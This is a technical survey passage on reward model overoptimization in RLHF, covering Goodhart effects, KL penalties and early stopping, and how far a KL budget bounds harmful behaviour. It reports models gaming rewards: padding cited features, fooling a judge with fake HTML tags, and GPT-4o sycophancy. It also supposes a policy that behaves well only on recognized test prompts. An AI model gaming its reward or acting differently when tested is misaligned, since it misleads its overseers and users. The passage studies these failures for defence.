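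Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the new data followed the predicted curve.

The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. The team also extrapolated it from the early part of each curve to the later part, but this was not a true advance prediction. The formula's slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't describe the first fraction of a nat. The team found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, whose curve is the only one a developer sees in an ordinary training run.

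### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy size while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so true quality peaked higher and after more optimization. More comparisons also helped, though the coefficients changed less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped considerably, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. Larger proxies did not need substantially fewer comparisons than smaller ones to pass the threshold, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may be peculiar to their setup, since it contradicted some of their other internal results.

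Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also found that true quality peaked higher with more comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to fit a law that links the KL budget to the amount of data.

Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This suggests that a developer might be able to reuse a budget on a larger model, though the evidence covers only two sizes.

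Developers can also collect new comparisons of the policy's latest responses, refit the reward model and continue training. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Then k rounds of length d/k give

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta \ln k).$$

Under these assumptions, the last round adds as much as the first. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a small policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, but some remained after four rounds with every variant they tried. Most variants gained less after the third round. Refitting the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results.

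### Why true reward turns down

Gao and colleagues interpret α and β using a classification of Goodhart effects by Manheim and Garrabrant.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose proxy reward is true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Some responses with high proxy rewards are good, and others are merely lucky. If we measure each quantity from its average, the expected true reward of a response with proxy reward c is

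$$c \cdot \frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward} + \text{variance of noise}}.$$

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward, so further optimization never reduces true reward. Gao and colleagues see this smaller gain in α, which is less than the slope of the proxy's own curve.

Extremal Goodhart arises when optimization produces responses unfamiliar to the reward model. A reward model that learned from ordinary answers to favor length may keep favoring it long after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn, and therefore β, mainly to this effect. If larger reward models judge unfamiliar responses better, the effect would also explain why β falls as reward models grow. However, Gao and colleagues did not vary noise and unfamiliarity separately, and they acknowledge that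 other kinds of noise could also make true reward fall.

Later experiments give the extremal explanation some support, because methods that penalize unfamiliar responses can remove the downturn. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, so it needed no gold model. Under several reward models, performance rose and then fell as n grew. Subtracting an estimate of uncertainty from each response's score kept performance improving. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested a training method that accounts for which responses the reward model can judge. With this method, proxy and gold reward rose together at three proxy sizes, while most of the methods compared with it still overoptimized.

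A rise followed by a fall is also not the only possible shape. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four for methods such as best-of-n: true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state a theorem that rules out anything else for any bounded true reward, but this is too broad. Suppose true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward of best-of-n is then

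$$0.9^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.999^n.$$

This rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at around n = 45, and climbs to 0.99 by n = 5,000. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if true reward changes direction at most once as proxy reward increases. A validator will rarely know whether this condition is met, which is a good reason not to trust a curve beyond its measured range.

### Training without a separate reward model

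Some methods train the policy directly on human comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), and IPO and SLiC are closely related. These methods raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model, so the policy in effect serves as its own reward model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using all three methods with seven penalty coefficients each. They measured quality by win rate, which is how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the human-written one. For every method, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with weaker penalties often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

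The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO. This may be compatible with Gao and colleagues' result on policy size, although the two seem to conflict. When the policy is its own reward model, a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were more robust.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially their best-of-n formula, did about as well. *RePO* (2025) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to a method with no reference model, using the average reward margin during training in place of KL divergence. The formula seems to fit many curves that rise and fall, so a good fit is only weak evidence that it will predict how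 a curve continues.

For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between the implicit reward's accuracy in classifying human preferences and the quality of the policy's summaries, so a validator could not have used that accuracy as an early warning of declining quality.

They trace the problem to comparisons that don't fully determine the policy. Suppose people disagree about responses A and B, so the data contain one comparison favoring each, and response C never appears. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, any policy that gives them equal probability minimizes the DPO loss, including one that answers C 99% of the time.

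### Checks and checklists

A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as a unit test or an answer match, rather than a learned reward model. It can still be a proxy, because the check may cover only part of what people want.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task whose true reward they could compute exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request, and cite the features of the request that determined the decision. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could work out which features mattered in each case. They trained the model for 150 steps against either the exact reward or a degraded version of it. True reward started at 0.731 in every run.

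| What the training reward checked | Final training reward | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| The exact set of reasons | same as true reward | 0.871 (mean of two runs) |
| Whether the cited features were enough to fix the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Whether the real reasons were among those cited | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Whether the decision was right | 1.000 | 0.714 |

In the second and third rows, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three had determined the outcome. In the last row, nearly every response received the maximum score almost from the start, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Other flawed checks, including one that used a language model as judge, did no harm.

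When the researchers repeated the experiment under other conditions, the check in the second row always led to a lower true reward than the exact reward did, and in 7 of 10 runs the difference exceeded two standard errors. The size of the loss did not replicate. A validator could therefore use this work to predict that a model will exploit such a check, but not how much quality it will lose.

Rubrics, which are checklists of written criteria, fall between exact checks and learned reward models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions while a second model checked each answer against a rubric.

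With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, performance on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, although the training reward did not reflect this decline. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, performance was still improving at the end of the run. Among criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit, the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% under the weaker checker. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar increase, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' result on policy size.

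Even with the better checker, it is unclear whether true reward rose in this experiment, because the judges disagreed. Those who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and less concise.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced a similar conflict between measures of quality in a product that 500 million people were using each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). It began releasing an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

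OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

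In the review before launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but no evaluation used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

We can learn little from this case about where true reward peaks, because OpenAI's account includes no KL divergence and no curve of reward against quality. The company had also changed the proxy, so a cap on KL divergence might not have helped. We can learn more about testing. The A/B test and the new reward signal both depended on whether users liked an answer, so the test was likely to miss the error that the reward had introduced.

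### What a gold reward model cannot show

Gold reward curves can also rise while answers get worse, because the gold model learned from labelers' choices and labelers may favor answers that only look right. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. They count the mismatch between labels and human intent as a second source of overoptimization, which their experiments do not capture. The gold and proxy models were also the same type of model, so their errors may be more alike than those of a reward model and a person.

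One of their published samples illustrates the problem. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", the standard answer, which got a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which got 0.55. A plot of gold reward for this prompt would show the change as an improvement.

Better measurement during training may not always help. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyzes when the information available in training is not enough to tell correct responses from ones that exploit the check.

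The curves also don't cover a policy that deliberately games its proxy, which Gao and colleagues call adversarial Goodhart. They thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might break down for more capable ones. Such a policy might suddenly discover a large reward error, with no gradual decline beforehand. It might also behave well on any prompt it recognized as a test. Gold reward on the test prompts would then keep rising, so a validator looking for the peak would not find one.

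## Does a KL penalty do more than stopping early?

Suppose a developer knows roughly how far a policy can move from the reference model before true reward starts to fall. The developer can stop training when the policy has moved that far, or add a KL penalty strong enough that the policy settles there. The penalty takes more work, because the developer has to choose β and score every response with the reference model. That work is worthwhile only if the penalty produces a better policy than stopping early would, or if nobody can be trusted to stop the run in time.

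### The penalty sweep

Gao and colleagues repeated their PPO experiment with a range of penalty strengths, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. When they plotted gold reward against KL divergence, the runs fell on the same curve. A stronger penalty made gold reward level off sooner, but at any given KL divergence the policy earned no more gold reward than one trained without a penalty. They describe the penalty's effect on gold reward as equivalent to early stopping.

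At the same KL divergence, penalized policies had higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones but no higher gold reward, so the extra proxy reward was all error. A developer who judges runs by proxy reward will therefore overrate a penalized run more than an unpenalized run stopped at the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Their unpenalized runs were also restrained, because PPO discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

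Even if a KL penalty and early stopping give equally good policies, they differ in what happens when nobody stops the run. A penalized policy should stay near the distance from the initial policy where it settled, while an unpenalized policy keeps moving away. Early stopping therefore needs someone to measure that distance during training and stop the run when it gets too large.

### Penalties with early stopping in every run

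Ackermann and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a KL penalty adds anything to early stopping, by using early stopping with and without one. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the finished policies by comparing their answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won.

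| Training method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The second and third rows differ by 4 to 9 points in the penalty's favor. They should be about equal if a penalty were only a way of stopping early. Some of that lead could come from tuning, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and kept the best, while the unpenalized runs had no such setting to tune. But tuning is a poor explanation for the lead on the largest model, which was the widest even though they tried only two strengths there.

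These results may differ from the earlier sweep's because these runs made only one update per batch of responses, so PPO's limit on each update had no effect. An explicit penalty may have supplied stability that the earlier runs already had. Neither team tested this explanation.

The same researchers also trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a small language model judging each answer. The policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. The researchers don't report stopping these runs early, so this comparison is less useful for our question. In the smaller model's run without a penalty, accuracy peaked early and then fell, so stopping sooner would have preserved some of it.

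When the reward is reliable, a penalty mostly prevents useful learning. With an exact check of the answer in place of the judge, the half-billion-parameter policy reached 52.1% without the penalty and 44.2% with it, although β was not tuned for this task.

### Resets against a lower β

In theory, resetting the reference model several times leads to the same policy as a single run with a proportionally lower β. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summarizing Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. One run had β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps, and the other had β = 0.06 and no resets. By step 1,200, when the two runs should match in theory, their proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

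None of the fixed β values tested matched the resets. A 1-billion-parameter policy won 62.2% of comparisons against the reference summaries with the best fixed β and 78.1% with resets. Two of the other three models tested also gained, by 8 and 16 points, but the strongest did not (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them). Lowering β in stages while keeping the original reference model recovered part of the gain.

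They explain this by the shape of the proxy reward. A reward model's errors often form narrow peaks, where a slight change to the policy would lose most of the score. After each reset, the gradient norm (how steeply the training objective changes as the policy changes) jumped, then fell once the proxy reward had leveled off. As it fell, the reward model also became more accurate on the policy's current responses. Continuing to train after the reward stops rising seems to move the policy off the narrow peaks and into flatter regions. Gradient regularization, the last row of the table, is meant to achieve the same result by penalizing large gradients directly, without a KL term.

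The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete. The comparison with a lower β is also slightly biased against the penalty, because the researchers put it in the training loss, where the usual k3 formula is too weak. The proof that resets match a lower β holds only for the exact penalty.

Still, two training methods reached similar proxy rewards but very different true rewards, so a KL ceiling can't be the only thing that determines quality.

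### Adding the penalty at the peak

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a penalty can prevent a decline that is about to begin. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model without a penalty until its score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, peaked. Then they resumed training from that checkpoint with four penalty strengths, measuring drift from the checkpoint.

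| β | What happened to the AIME24 score |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fell immediately |
| 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | Improved briefly, then fell |
| 1.0 | Held steady, with little further learning |

The pattern was the same with k2, which implements the penalty correctly, so a faulty formula does not explain it. Measuring drift from the original base model instead made performance deteriorate rapidly.

Huang and colleagues blame the direction of the KL divergence. The usual KL penalty increases little when a policy abandons responses that the reference model often gives, so the policy can narrow to a few solution methods while the penalized divergence stays low. After 100 steps, stronger penalties had greatly reduced the divergence in the penalized direction but had reduced it much less in the opposite direction.

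They had more success when they added one correct answer from the reference model to each group of responses during training and adjusted the objective to account for this mixture. The AIME24 score rose from 37.1% at the old peak to 43.0% after 200 more steps. They chose checkpoints by AIME24 score, so the results on other tests are better evidence. Those scores also rose, from 15.2% to 18.1% on AIME25 and from 69.4% to 76.1% on AMC. A developer who had stopped at the first peak would have missed these gains.

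This experiment is only indirect evidence about flawed proxies. The training reward and the test both check whether the answer is right, so the gap is between performance on familiar problems and performance on new ones. Under Lambert's distinction, this is closer to overfitting than to overoptimization. The experiment does show that a range of ordinary penalties can delay a decline without preventing it, and that a developer who checks a penalized run too soon may wrongly conclude that the penalty prevented the decline.

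### Limiting movement without repairing the proxy

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object to KL limits on principle, because a policy kept close to the reference policy is still maximizing a flawed score. They call KL control a "last-resort hedge" and argue that developers should correct the reward instead.

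For each prompt, their method considers every set of scores that differs from the reward model's by at most δ points in total. A policy's regret under one of these sets is how far it falls short of the best policy for that set. The method picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. In practice, this adds a bonus to the rewards used in GRPO, and δ grows as the policy drifts, so KL divergence still determines how much to distrust the reward model.

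They compared nine training methods on a half-billion-parameter policy, averaging five runs of each and scoring the results with a separate gold reward model. Their method reached the highest peak, 1.43 points above the starting policy, against 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Their method peaked at 32 nats. Two others peaked at 33 nats with much lower gold rewards, 0.94 for an average of several reward models and 0.79 for a standard worst-case method. So a ceiling of 33 nats would have allowed both the best and the worst policies in the comparison.

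However, none of the nine methods used a KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't test the objection to KL penalties. Their own correction can also do worse than a tight KL limit. In the answer-length example, the reward model gives the padded answer 1.5 points and the short one 1.0. With δ = 1, the exact solution pads 75% of the time. As δ grows, that share falls toward half but never below it, because the lower-scoring answer never gets the higher probability. The reference model pads only 20% of the time, so a tight KL limit would keep average true reward near 0.96, while the corrected reward would allow at most 0.90.

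A KL limit doesn't correct the proxy's flaws, as the objection says. But discounting all the scores equally doesn't correct a reversed ranking either, and when nobody knows the direction of the proxy's errors, staying close to the starting policy may be the better hedge.

### A stopping rule with a proof

Stopping early usually relies on judgment, but *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule that provably stops optimization before true reward can fall. The rule applies to small environments with finitely many states and actions, such as a grid that an agent crosses to reach a goal.

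They first represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If $\eta$ is this list of frequencies and $R$ is the list of rewards, the policy's expected total reward is $\eta \cdot R$. The points for all possible policies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners are policies that never randomize. A reward function gives a direction in this space, and a policy scores higher the further its point lies in that direction.

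The proxy reward and the true reward are two such arrows. We discard any part of them that points out of the space containing the polytope, then measure the angle θ between them. At 0°, the two rewards rank all policies identically. Below 90°, a small step along the proxy arrow from inside the polytope always increases true reward.

Optimizing the proxy can start to lower the true reward when training reaches the boundary of the polytope. In an invented example, a single prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with proxy scores of 3, 2 and 0 and true rewards of 2, 3 and 0. The polytope is a triangle, and training starts in the middle and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

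| Stage | Probability of A, B, C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Reaches the edge | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Reaches the corner | 1, 0, 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Both rewards rank C last, so the first stretch of optimization, which mostly removes C, improves both. Once C is gone, the only way left to raise the proxy is to shift probability from B to A, and the two rewards rank A and B differently.

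The stopping rule follows from the angles. Let φ be the angle between the direction of travel and the proxy arrow, so that each unit of distance raises proxy reward by $\|R_{\text{proxy}}\|\cos\varphi$. The true arrow is at most θ away from the proxy arrow. In the worst case it leans directly away from the direction of travel, at an angle of φ + θ, and true reward falls if that exceeds 90°. This happens when cos φ is less than sin θ, so training should stop as soon as

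$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta\;\|R_{\text{proxy}}\|.$$

In the example θ is 38°, and sin θ is 0.62. On the first stretch the policy moves straight along the proxy arrow, and cos φ is 1. Along the edge cos φ drops to 0.33, so the rule stops training at the edge, with a true reward of 2.4. (Anyone who implements the rule should follow the paper's corollary, because its pseudocode has the inequality reversed.)

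The rule can stop training too early because it has to prevent a drop in true reward for every possible true reward within the angle. If the true rewards had been 3, 1 and 0, which are also within 38° of the proxy, stopping at the edge would have left true reward at 2.2, while further training would have raised it to 3.0.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule on grids, trees and randomly generated environments, with proxies at a range of angles from the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it. On average, the rule reduced the reward by between 10% and 44%, depending on the type and size of the environment, and by less when the angle was small. About four-fifths of the experiments had no decline to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward in them. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where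 avoiding a decline is essential.

### Could anyone know the angle?

The researchers could supply θ because they had built both reward functions. For other cases, they suggest estimating it from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data, or measuring it with expert judgments. An overestimate only makes training stop sooner, but an underestimate removes the guarantee, and the result can then be as bad as without early stopping.

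It is hard to see how anyone could reliably estimate the angle for a language model. With a single prompt, the cosine of the angle is the correlation between proxy and true reward across all possible responses, weighted equally. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, so the angle depends almost entirely on how the reward model scores gibberish. A developer can measure the correlation on responses that models actually give, but that is a different quantity, and it may be much higher because the reward model was trained on similar text.

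The rule would be strict even if the correlation were high. A correlation of 0.9 gives an angle of 26°, so training would have to stop once the proxy gain per unit of distance fell below 44% of its maximum. At a correlation of 0.7, the threshold would be 71%.

Evidence from language models suggests that, without the proof, we can't rely on a slowdown in proxy reward as a warning. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxy reward eventually rose in a roughly straight line against the square root of KL divergence, the nearest equivalent of distance, even after gold reward had peaked.

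### Signals for when to stop

A developer who doesn't know the angle has to use other evidence to decide when to stop. None of the experiments above compared the possible kinds of evidence as stopping signals, so the case for each rests partly on reasoning.

**Fresh human ratings** are the most direct check. People can compare answers from the current policy and an earlier checkpoint without knowing which is which. With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a 57% preference for the older answers. Detecting a 51% preference at two standard errors takes about 10,000 comparisons. Ratings will therefore reveal a decline only some time after quality has peaked, and they can miss rare but dangerous responses.

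A developer who also uses fresh ratings to refit the reward model should keep some of them out of the refitting, because ratings used to refit the model are no longer an independent check. Ratings used to choose a checkpoint aren't an independent check either. If a developer tests twenty checkpoints and keeps the best, that checkpoint's score will be partly luck, so a validator should ask for a new measurement on different prompts.

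Measuring **disagreement among reward models** costs much less. The developer fits several models and watches for the point where their scores for the policy's responses diverge. Unfamiliar responses should produce disagreement, but errors that all the models share, such as scoring padded responses higher because the labelers did, will not.

Wang and colleagues also tested a related method that subtracted the models' disagreement from the reward during training. It peaked at a gold reward of 1.00, slightly better than averaging the same models (0.94) but worse than GRPO with a single reward model (1.27). This is weak support for using disagreement as a guide to quality. A developer who trains against disagreement also shouldn't use it to decide when to stop, because the policy may have learned to find responses that all the models overrate.

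The gradient norm can be measured in any training run with almost no extra computation. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a policy against the small judge without any restraint, the norm rose as the policy began to exploit the judge. But in their summarization runs it also jumped after each reset, when the policy was improving quickly, so a rise alone doesn't show that the policy is exploiting the judge. They also warn that a reward model might have broad, flat errors, and that a policy exploiting one of these would have a misleadingly low gradient norm.

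Because these signals are so unreliable, it may be better to use them to pause training than to end it. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their criterion this way, to decide when the developer needs more information about the true reward. Disagreement or a rising gradient norm could likewise trigger a round of human ratings. A false alarm would then lead to some extra labeling rather than the loss of any further improvement.

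## What does a KL budget guarantee?

According to Premise 2, a policy close to the reference model cannot gain much from reward errors. We can prove this for the average reward error, provided that extreme errors are rare enough. A KL budget protects much less against a specific rare behavior, because KL divergence averages the log of the probability ratio, and a log grows slowly. Some other limits control rare behaviors better, but they restrict training more or are harder to measure.

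### How far an average can move

The proof starts from the penalized objective. Its highest possible value is $\beta \ln Z$, which the optimal policy reaches and no other policy exceeds. If we set β to 1 and replace the reward with any quantity $f$, this becomes the entropy inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{f}].$$

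Now let $X$ be a quantity that is normally distributed over the reference model's responses, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. We choose $f = t(X-\mu)$ for some positive number $t$. For a normal distribution the last term is then $t^2\sigma^2/2$. With a budget of K nats, dividing by $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X] - \mu \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every $t$, so we can pick the one that makes the right side smallest, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$. The result is

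$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X] - \mu \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

Aouad and colleagues use these steps to limit the gain in gold reward, but $X$ can be anything we can score, including reward error or harm. The bound holds for every policy within the budget, however the developer trained it. The average of $X$ can move by at most 0.45σ at 0.1 nats, 1.4σ at 1 nat and 4.5σ at 10 nats. The bound is tight for a normal distribution, because shifting the whole distribution by $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ gives a KL divergence of exactly K nats.

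The same bound covers quantities with lighter tails than a normal distribution, as long as σ is large enough that $\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{t(X-\mu)}]$ never exceeds $t^2\sigma^2/2$. If a score has a fixed range, setting σ to half the width of that range always meets this condition. The mean of a harm score between 0 and 1 can therefore rise by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, which is 0.1 at 0.02 nats. The bound is 1 or more at budgets of at least 2 nats, so a developer who knows only the score's range learns nothing from it.

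The standard deviation measured on a sample can be far too small to use as σ. Suppose harm is 1 for one response in a million and 0 for the rest. Its standard deviation is 0.001, so the formula would limit harm to 0.14% of responses at 1 nat, but the true maximum is 9.5%. The smallest σ that makes the bound valid for every KL budget in this example is 0.19.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL budget keeps the average of any light-tailed quantity finite, and that the most the average can move shrinks to zero as the budget does. The average can still move much further than it would under a normal distribution. For an exponentially distributed quantity, 10 nats can move it by 12.6 standard deviations instead of 4.5. For heavy-tailed quantities there is no bound, as the next section explains.

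### Applying the bound to reward error

If reward error has spread σ and satisfies the conditions above, subtracting its largest possible rise from the gain in proxy reward gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward:

$$\text{gain in true reward} \ge \text{gain in proxy reward} - \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

With σ = 0.5 points and a budget of 10 nats, reward error can rise by up to 2.2 points. A run that gained 3 points of proxy reward has therefore gained at least 0.8 points of true reward, but a run that gained 1 point may have lost up to 1.2. To keep the rise in error within 0.3 points, the developer needs a budget of at most 0.18 nats.

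A validator could estimate σ by having people carefully rate some of the reference model's responses and comparing the ratings with the reward model's scores. The shape of the error distribution's tail is much harder to check. If errors are normally distributed, a typical response from the worst policy within 10 nats has an error 4.5σ above the reference average, and the reference model produces an error at least that large about once in 250,000 responses. A thousand rated responses provide almost no evidence about that part of the distribution, so at 10 nats the validator mostly relies on the assumption that errors are normal.

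### Rare behaviors

For some behaviors, such as giving instructions for a poison, a validator cares about how often they occur more than about any average score. Suppose the reference model shows a behavior with probability $p$, and training raises it to $q$. The cheapest way to do this is to multiply the probability of every response that shows the behavior by $q/p$, and that of every other response by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. Changing the proportions within either group only adds to the divergence. Any policy with a budget of K nats therefore satisfies

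$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le K.$$

Solving for the largest $q$ gives the highest frequency that each budget permits:

| KL budget (nats) | Reference: one in a thousand | Reference: one in a million | Reference: one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 52% |

Making a behavior a thousand times rarer in the reference model only lowers its maximum frequency under a 1-nat budget from 9.5% to 5.9%. The effect is small because the KL divergence, which Kwa and colleagues approximate as $q\ln(q/p)$ for small frequencies, depends on the reference probability $p$ only through its logarithm. Each thousandfold reduction in $p$ therefore adds just 6.9 nats to the divergence needed to make the behavior certain.

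The numbers in the table are worst cases, which a policy would reach only by using its whole KL budget on one behavior. Training uses the budget on whatever raises proxy reward, so a behavior that the reward model scores low should become rarer. But a validator who has only the KL figure can't rule out the worst cases, and anyone worried about undiscovered reward errors can't assume that the reward model scores the behavior low.

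A KL budget limits gibberish much better than it limits fluent harmful answers. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model scored highly. Their reference model, a chatbot, had a probability of about $e^{-1340}$ of writing the highest-scoring one. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the reference model. If the policy instead gave a fluent harmful answer 1% of the time, and the reference model gave that answer one time in a million, the distance would be 0.08 nats.

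### Concentration on a few prompts

The table assumes that the policy changes equally on every prompt. Suppose instead that it shows the one-in-a-million behavior every time on 1% of prompts, such as all questions about a particular medicine, and does not change on the others. Its KL divergence is then 13.8 nats on the affected prompts but only 0.14 nats averaged over all prompts.

If the 0.14 nats were spread evenly across prompts, the behavior could appear in 1.6% of responses to each one. Concentrating the divergence on questions about the medicine makes the behavior somewhat less common overall, but anyone who asks about the medicine gets it every time. Both policies are consistent with an average of 0.14 nats.

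Average reward error is less vulnerable to this. If reward error has the same spread σ on every prompt, the bound on each prompt grows with the square root of that prompt's divergence. Uneven spending can therefore shift the average error less than even spending can, so the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ still holds when K is the average divergence across prompts.

A validator can detect divergence concentrated on a small share of prompts by asking for the largest per-prompt values, since 13.8 nats would stand out among zeros. This works only if the test includes an affected prompt. If 1% of prompts are affected, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including none of them. A cap of 0.14 nats on each prompt would limit the behavior's probability to 1.6% everywhere, but nobody can measure the divergence on prompts nobody has thought to test.

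### Concentration on a few tokens

Divergence can also concentrate within a response. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a way to train models on mathematics without an answer key. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a solution receives a reward if its final answer matches the most common one. GRPO applies its penalty to each token separately.

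They offer a short proof that this arrangement favors changing the final answer over changing the reasoning. The penalty on a token is never negative and is zero only where the policy matches the reference model. A policy that changes its reasoning can be penalized at hundreds of tokens, while one that changes only its answer is penalized at a few. Since the reward depends only on the answer, both receive the same reward for the same answer. In their experiments, accuracy under majority voting often rose and then fell sharply, while the model converged on the same final answer across whole batches of different problems. Training stayed stable when they blocked updates to the answer tokens.

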